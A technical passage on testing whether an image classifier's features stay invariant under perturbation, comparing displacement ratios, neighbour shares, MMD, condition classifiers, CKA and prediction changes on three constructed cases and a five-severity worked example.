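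The two invented datasets are useful for trying the tests because the right answers are known. In Case A, every copy moves 30 in its own direction, and in Case B, all copies move by the same vector of length 22.4. Neither movement changes the predictions. A third dataset, Case C, adds a harmful movement, in which every copy shifts by 10 along the axis that separates the two classes. The classes lie 17.3 apart on this axis, with the decision boundary 8.7 from each, so every copy from one class crosses the boundary and accuracy falls to 50%.

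### How far each image moves

The displacement ratio divides the typical distance within pairs by the typical distance between clean images of the same class:

$$R = \frac{\operatorname{median}_i\, \lVert z_i' - z_i \rVert}{\operatorname{median}_{i \ne j,\; c_i = c_j} \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert}.$$

Here $c_i$ is the class of image $i$. The denominator is 10 in all three cases, so $R$ is 3.0 in Case A, 2.2 in Case B and 1.0 in Case C. Pointwise invariance fails in all of them.

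A stricter baseline is the distance from each copy to a different clean image of its class. In Case A that distance is $\sqrt{1{,}000} \approx 31.6$, so a copy is only 5% closer to its own original than to any other image of the class. In all three cases, the copy's nearest clean vector is still its own original, so a large displacement doesn't mean that a copy can no longer be matched to its original.

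Pairs also show how much of the movement is common to all images. With $\delta_i = z_i' - z_i$, the shared fraction is

$$\beta = \frac{\left\lVert \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \delta_i \right\rVert^2}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert \delta_i \rVert^2}.$$

This percentage is 1% in Case A, the value expected by chance from 100 unrelated movements ($1/n$), and 100% in Cases B and C. Researchers can compute it in a line of code and use it to determine which of the two opposite distortions to expect from t-SNE.

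The ratio does not account for direction. Case C has the smallest ratio but is the only case in which the classifier fails. A few features with very large variance can also dominate both distances. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation on clean images helps, as long as the same constants are used for clean and perturbed images, because separate constants for the perturbed images would remove part of the movement.

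### Neighbours from the other condition

For each perturbed vector, find the $k$ nearest vectors among all the others, clean and perturbed, leaving out its own original. The share of clean vectors among them is

$$s_{P \to C} = \frac{1}{nk} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \#\{\text{clean vectors among the } k \text{ nearest to } z_i'\},$$

and $s_{C \to P}$ is the same quantity with the conditions exchanged. If the distributions match and the two sets are equally large, both shares are about 50%.

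At $k = 30$, Case A gives 100% in one direction and 0% in the other. The perturbed vectors lie further from each other than from the clean ones, so every vector's nearest neighbours are clean. The two shares average 50%, the same as for perfect mixing, so reporting only the average would hide the largest movement of the three cases. In Cases B and C both shares are 0%.

Neighbour shares can also make a small movement look large. If the shared shift in Case B had length 1 instead of 22.4, a perturbed vector would have squared distances of 100 to perturbed vectors of its class and 101 to clean ones, and both shares would still be 0%. Real distances vary more, which weakens the effect, but distances in high-dimensional data are often similar enough for it to matter. A paper should therefore report the shares together with the displacement ratio.

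### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two distributions through the average similarity of their members. For clean vectors $a, a'$ and perturbed vectors $b, b'$, all drawn independently,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[\kappa(a,a')] + \mathbb{E}[\kappa(b,b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[\kappa(a,b)], \qquad \kappa(a,b) = e^{-\lVert a-b\rVert^2/2s^2}.$$

A common choice for the bandwidth $s$ is the median distance between vectors. For the clean vectors in the three cases this is 20. Leaving out each vector's comparison with itself and with its own copy, the results are:

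- Case A: $0.743 + 0.078 - 2(0.241) = 0.34$
- Case B: $0.743 + 0.743 - 2(0.398) = 0.69$
- Case C: $0.743 + 0.743 - 2(0.682) = 0.12$

The harmful shift has the smallest discrepancy by a wide margin.

A value such as 0.34 is hard to interpret without a scale. Wang uses as a floor the discrepancy between labelled clean images and the cleanest-looking part of the unlabelled pool, and expresses other discrepancies as multiples of it. The aim is to find a synthetic corruption that resembles an unknown one. For a pool degraded by a mixture of noise and blur, the discrepancy exceeded the floor by 27 times the floor's value with the best operator in a fixed library, but by only 0.15 times with an operator fitted to the pool. Training with the fitted operator raised accuracy on corrupted images of known classes from 28.1% to 42.8%. For glass blur on the same dataset, fitting reduced the excess only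 from 36 to 15 times the floor, and accuracy stayed below 5%. These are single runs, but they suggest that the scaled discrepancy is useful in practice for judging whether two corruptions affect features similarly.

A researcher can test whether a discrepancy exceeds chance by shuffling the condition labels many times and recomputing the discrepancy after each shuffle. This is only valid if the labels are exchangeable, a condition that is harder to satisfy when the clean and perturbed vectors come from the same images. The simplest fix is to split the images in two, take clean vectors from one half and perturbed vectors from the other, and repeat with different splits.

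The bandwidth has to be chosen as carefully as perplexity in t-SNE. With a very wide kernel, the test compares little more than the two averages. The squared distance between the averages is 500 in Case B but only 9 in Case A, so such a test would barely detect the difference in Case A. With a very narrow kernel, almost every pair has a similarity of zero.

A small discrepancy also doesn't guarantee that the perturbed features lie where the classifier has had training data. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* compares a problem in which the source data cover the whole region occupied by the target data with one in which they cover only part of it. The discrepancy is smaller in the second problem, although only the first allows a classifier to learn the target labels from source data.

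### A classifier that guesses the condition

If clean and perturbed features have the same distribution, no classifier can tell them apart better than chance. The test is to train a classifier to distinguish them on some of the images and measure its error $\epsilon$ on the rest. An image and its perturbed copy should be on the same side of the split, or the classifier can exploit their resemblance.

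The error converts into a distance. Suppose the classifier says "perturbed" for a share $p_P$ of perturbed vectors and a share $p_C$ of clean ones. With equal numbers of each, its error is

$$\epsilon = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1 - p_P) + p_C\right], \qquad \text{so} \qquad p_P - p_C = 1 - 2\epsilon.$$

The largest such difference that any classifier of a permitted type can reach is the $\mathcal{H}$-divergence between the two distributions, as Zhao and colleagues define it. The original definition has an additional factor of 2, which gives the proxy A-distance

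$$\hat d_{\mathcal{A}} = 2(1 - 2\epsilon).$$

The distance is 0 for an error of 50% and 2 for a perfect classifier. With 2,000 independent held-out vectors, an error estimate near 50% is accurate to within about two percentage points, and the distance to within about 0.09.

The result depends heavily on which types of classifier are permitted. Zhao and colleagues point out that if the only permitted classifiers give every input the same answer, the divergence is zero for any two distributions. Case A shows the same problem with a less trivial classifier. A linear condition classifier can separate its training vectors perfectly by using the sum of their noise vectors as its weights. The noise in a held-out copy is at right angles to all of those noise vectors, so the copy gets the same score as its original. One answer in each pair is therefore wrong, which makes the error exactly 50% and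 the A-distance 0.

A classifier that uses vector length, however, can separate the conditions in Case A without error. Measured from the average clean vector, clean vectors have a length of about 11 and perturbed ones about 32, so any threshold between those lengths works. A near-chance result from a linear classifier is therefore evidence only that the conditions are not *linearly* separable. Researchers should also try at least one non-linear classifier, and even then a better classifier could raise $\hat d_{\mathcal{A}}$.

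In Case B, a linear condition classifier makes no errors, because the perturbation raises $v \cdot z$ by 500 for every image. In Case C, the shift runs along the class axis and puts perturbed images of one class between the two clean classes, so the best linear rule errs on 25% of held-out vectors. This test therefore also makes the harmless shift in Case B look worse than the harmful shift in Case C.

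### Centred kernel alignment

CKA is often the only full-space measurement in a robustness paper. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes it as the cosine of the angle between two centred kernel matrices. For the linear version, let $K$ hold the products $z_i \cdot z_j$ for clean images and $K'$ the products $z_i' \cdot z_j'$ for their copies. With $C = I - \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$,

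$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(K C K' C)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(K C K C)\,\operatorname{tr}(K' C K' C)}}.$$

Multiplying by $C$ removes any shared shift, so CKA is 1 in both Case B and Case C, even though half the predictions in Case C are wrong. In Case A, CKA is 0.72.

The CKA of 0.72 comes almost entirely from class structure. Because all images of a class are equally far apart in this example, shuffling the copies within each class leaves CKA at exactly 0.72. Real features have more structure within a class, and the same shuffle can show how much of a high score comes from that structure.

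Raw CKA scores are also unreliable because unrelated features get positive scores, which grow with the number of features relative to the number of inputs, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Their calculation assumes independent features of equal variance. Extending it to CKA gives an expected score of about $d/(n+d)$ for two unrelated sets of $d$ features computed on $n$ inputs. With 512 features, that is 0.05 for 10,000 images but 0.72 for 200. The features of a trained network have unequal variances, which usually lowers the chance level, but it may still be above zero. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) also warns that CKA can be spuriously high when there are many features per input.

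Gröger and colleagues correct for this by shuffling which input in one set belongs to which input in the other. If $\tau$ is the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores (with the observed score included), the calibrated score is

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right).$$

Calibration changed the conclusion of earlier work that vision and language models become more alike as they grow. The correlation between similarity and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 when similarity was measured by linear CKA, but stayed near 0.85 when it was measured by nearest-neighbour overlap. The chance level of neighbour overlap is only $k/(n-1)$, regardless of the number of features.

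However, this calibration does not test robustness. Its null hypothesis is that the two sets of features have no relationship at all, and rejecting that hypothesis is far from showing that the features are unchanged. In Case A the shuffled scores average 0.13 and $\tau$ is 0.15, so the calibrated score is about two thirds and highly significant, even though every copy has moved three times the within-class distance.

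Bias correction can make CKA even worse at detecting movement in the features. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the upward bias to comparing each input with itself, and describes an estimator that sets the diagonals of both kernel matrices to zero. In Case A, the noise vectors are at right angles to each other and to the clean data, so the noise changes only the diagonal. CKA computed from the corrected terms is therefore exactly 1, despite a movement of 30. The correction makes sense for brain recordings, where the noise is a nuisance, but in a robustness experiment the noise may be the subject of the study.

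Xiong and colleagues prove that CKA has no unbiased estimator, and they study a distance between centred kernels whose square does. Like CKA, that distance ignores a shift shared by all the feature vectors. They also give more widely useful advice, which is to resample the inputs to get an uncertainty interval, but to use a permutation test when the true distance may be zero, because resampling is unreliable there. For brain recordings they resample neurons as well, which is unnecessary when the claim concerns one classifier whose features are all available.

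A CKA score below 1 shows that the arrangement of the points has changed, but not that information has been lost. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) describes two instances of the same four-neuron code that differ only in an arbitrary angle and can have a CKA of 0.82.

### What happens to the predictions

The most direct test runs the existing classifier on perturbed inputs at every severity. Accuracy and agreement are separate results. If $b$ images change from right to wrong and $c$ from wrong to right, accuracy falls by $(b-c)/n$, while agreement also counts images that change from one wrong answer to another. An approximate 95% interval for the fall in accuracy is

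$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose that, out of 10,000 images, the perturbation changes $b = 700$ predictions from correct to incorrect and $c = 200$ from incorrect to correct. Accuracy then falls by 5.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 4.4 to 5.6. The predictions before and after perturbation agree on at most 91% of images, because at least these 900 changed.

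In Case B, no prediction changes. A new linear classifier trained on centred clean features would normally keep its predictions too, because those features don't vary along $v$ and so training gives that direction no weight.

The noise in Case A, as constructed, also doesn't change any predictions. If the noise vectors instead pointed in random directions, predictions would still rarely change, because in a high-dimensional space only a small part of each vector would lie along the class axis. That component would have a standard deviation of $30/\sqrt{D}$ in $D$ dimensions. For 2,000 dimensions this is 0.67, and the boundary is 13 standard deviations away. For 512 dimensions it is 1.3, and the boundary is 6.5 standard deviations away. Even in 201 dimensions, the fewest that can hold the example, only about one prediction in 50,000 would change.

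Training a second linear classifier on perturbed features and testing it on held-out perturbed features helps explain why the existing classifier lost accuracy. If the new classifier does well where the existing one fails, the class information is still there but has moved. This happens in Case C, where the existing classifier gets 50% and a new one gets 100%. If both fail, the information is gone, or at least a linear classifier can no longer recover it.

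*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* reports an experiment of this kind with real networks. The source data contained all ten handwritten digits, and the researchers removed digits from the target data one at a time. As they did, the domain-adversarial network, which matches the features of the two domains, did steadily worse on the target. But when they kept its features fixed and fitted a new predictor to target labels, the new predictor performed almost as well as a network trained fully on the target. The features therefore still contained the digits' identities. An embedding plot with poorer class separation would not have shown whether they did.

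Side by side, the tests give these results:

| Test | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement ratio | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Shared fraction of movement | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| Clean share among neighbours of perturbed vectors | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Perturbed share among neighbours of clean vectors | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MMD² | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| Error of best linear condition classifier | 50% | 0% | 25% |
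| CKA, uncorrected | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CKA, bias-corrected | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Predictions unchanged | 100% | 100% | 50% |

None of the feature measurements shows that Case C is the dangerous one. They describe how the features moved, but only the classifier's weights determine whether that movement matters.

### Matched features with wrong labels

Passing a distributional test does not guarantee accuracy either. In a counterexample from Zhao and colleagues, matching source and target features have opposite labels. MMD is 0 and the best condition classifier is wrong half the time, yet the label classifier's error rates on source and target add up to 1.

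Zhao and colleagues also prove a bound that locates the trouble more precisely than the older one with $\lambda^*$. Let $f_S$ and $f_T$ be the best labelling rules for source and target. Then

$$\varepsilon_T \le \varepsilon_S + d + \min\left\{\mathbb{E}_S|f_S - f_T|,\; \mathbb{E}_T|f_S - f_T|\right\},$$

where $d$ again measures the distance between the distributions. In the feature space of the counterexample $d$ is 0 and the last term is 1. In domain adaptation nobody can measure that term, because the target has no labels. A corruption benchmark does have labels for perturbed images, and $\mathbb{E}_T|f_S - f_T|$ is simply the error of the best clean rule on perturbed data. Researchers can therefore estimate directly the one quantity that an overlap plot leaves out.

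Matching the distributions can even be harmful if the classes are not equally common in both conditions. Zhao and colleagues prove that

$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\left(d_{\mathrm{JS}}(Y_S, Y_T) - d_{\mathrm{JS}}(Z_S, Z_T)\right)^2$$

whenever the difference in brackets is positive. Here $d_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, $Y$ stands for the labels and $Z$ for the features. If two classes are equally common in the clean data but split 90 to 10 in the perturbed data, perfectly matched features force the two error rates to add up to at least 7%. CIFAR-10-C uses the same images in every condition, so there the bound is zero and places no limit on accuracy. It would apply to photographs collected in real fog, which might contain more cars and fewer birds than the clean set.

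In experiments with three sets of digit images, target accuracy rose quickly at the start of adaptation and then declined slowly while accuracy on the source training data kept improving. The datasets contained different proportions of each digit, so the decline fits the theory, though other kinds of overtraining could contribute.

*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* traces a similar failure to lost information. In its example, each input has two coordinates between −1 and 1, and the label is 1 when the second coordinate is positive. The coordinates always have opposite signs in the source data and the same sign in the target data. A network that keeps only one coordinate can classify the source perfectly with either. Either choice also gives features whose distributions match perfectly across the two domains, because each coordinate is evenly spread from −1 to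 1 in both. A rule learned on the source from the second coordinate classifies every target point correctly, while one learned from the first gets every target point wrong.

The original two coordinates contained enough information for both domains, but discarding the second destroyed that information. No comparison of the remaining feature's distributions can detect the loss, but comparing each clean point with its perturbed version can. Suppose the perturbation reverses the sign of the first coordinate, which turns source points into target points. A network that keeps only the second coordinate then has a displacement ratio of 0, and one that keeps only the first has a ratio of 3.4.

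### Features that discard too much

Even exact pointwise invariance can be a defect if the features stay the same when the content of the image changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so if a classifier maps it to 512 features, there are at least 2,560 independent directions around almost any image in which a very small change leaves the features unchanged. Experiments are needed to determine whether larger changes of this kind alter what a person sees.

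Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) examined invariance in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, using networks that can reconstruct an image from its features. They combined the features that determine one image's class scores with the remaining features of another image, then reconstructed an input from the combination. The result looked like the second image but had the class scores of the first. They argue that standard training causes this invariance because it rewards a network for using enough evidence to get the label right, but not for using all of it.

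In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) adjusted noise until an ordinary network's activations at a chosen layer matched those for a natural image or sound. Later layers then respond to the resulting "metamer" as they do to the original. People often could not recognise metamers made from late layers, although some changes in training, including adversarial training, made them more recognisable.

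An image and its metamer have almost zero displacement, so they would pass every invariance test in this section. A robustness claim therefore also needs a control showing that the features move and the prediction changes when an edit changes the correct label, for example by replacing the cat in a photograph with a dog.

### A report on five severities

Suppose a paper claims that a CIFAR-10 classifier's features are invariant to Gaussian noise at severities 1 to 5. The researchers should choose the layer and the tolerances before looking at the results, for example a displacement ratio below 0.3 and a loss of accuracy below one percentage point. These tolerances are a judgement, and another task might need stricter ones. The claim then means that the whole confidence interval for each measure lies within its tolerance. Finding no significant difference is not enough, because the test may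 have used too few images to detect one.

A workable procedure is:

1. Use the same test images at every severity, and keep each image with its copies whenever the data are split or resampled.
2. Report accuracy, agreement, displacement ratio and shared fraction for every severity, overall and by class. Resample images within classes 1,000 times to obtain 95% intervals.
3. Report both neighbour shares, MMD, and the held-out errors of a linear and a non-linear condition classifier. Repeat the MMD test within each class.
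4. Train one new linear classifier on clean features and one on perturbed features from the training images, and test both on perturbed test images.
5. Train the network itself at least five times and show every run, since intervals from resampled images don't cover variation in training.

These tests need three controls. Comparing two separate sets of clean images shows what results MMD, the neighbour shares and the condition classifiers give when there is no perturbation. Adding artificial shifts of known length to clean features shows the smallest shift each test can detect. Applying the noise again with a different random seed shows how far apart two noisy copies of the same image lie, and so how much of the movement depends on the particular noise.

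Testing many layers and reporting the best one inflates the result. Gröger and colleagues correct for this in similarity scores by shuffling the inputs in the same way for all layers, recording the highest score from each shuffle, and comparing the reported maximum with those maxima. The same idea works for the largest MMD over five severities.

A worked example shows why no single row is enough. It uses the clean vectors from the three cases, and severity $s$ shifts every copy by $4.47s$, with a component of $2s$ along the class axis and the other component at right angles to it. The smallest margin is the distance to the decision boundary for the class that moves towards it, and a negative value means the class has crossed the boundary.

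| Severity | Displacement ratio | MMD² | Linear condition classifier error | Smallest margin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0% | 6.7 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0% | 4.7 | 100% |
| 3 | 1.34 | 0.28 | 0% | 2.7 | 100% |
| 4 | 1.79 | 0.47 | 0% | 0.7 | 100% |
| 5 | 2.24 | 0.66 | 0% | −1.3 | 50% |

Judged by accuracy alone, the network looks completely robust up to severity 4 and then suddenly fails. The condition classifier is already perfect at severity 1, so its accuracy shows that the features have shifted but not that the shift is growing. Displacement and MMD grow steadily, but they would look much the same if the whole shift were harmless. The margin links the shift to the drop in accuracy because it measures movement in the direction that the classifier uses, and it shrinks by 2 at every step. In a network with ten classes, the margin is the smallest distance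 from a feature vector to any boundary of its correct class region, and researchers can report its lower percentiles.

An embedding plot can still be worth including beside this table because it may reveal something that nobody thought to test, such as a group of dark photographs that separates from its class at severity 3. The researchers can then define that group by an image property and test it on images that were not in the plot. For this purpose, the plot should show clean and perturbed points in one layout, mark class and condition separately, join a sample of clean-perturbed pairs with lines, and appear for several seeds. As an alternative to a two-dimensional layout, *HOLE* offers heat maps of the distances between classes in the full feature space, with a tree showing the order in which groups merge.
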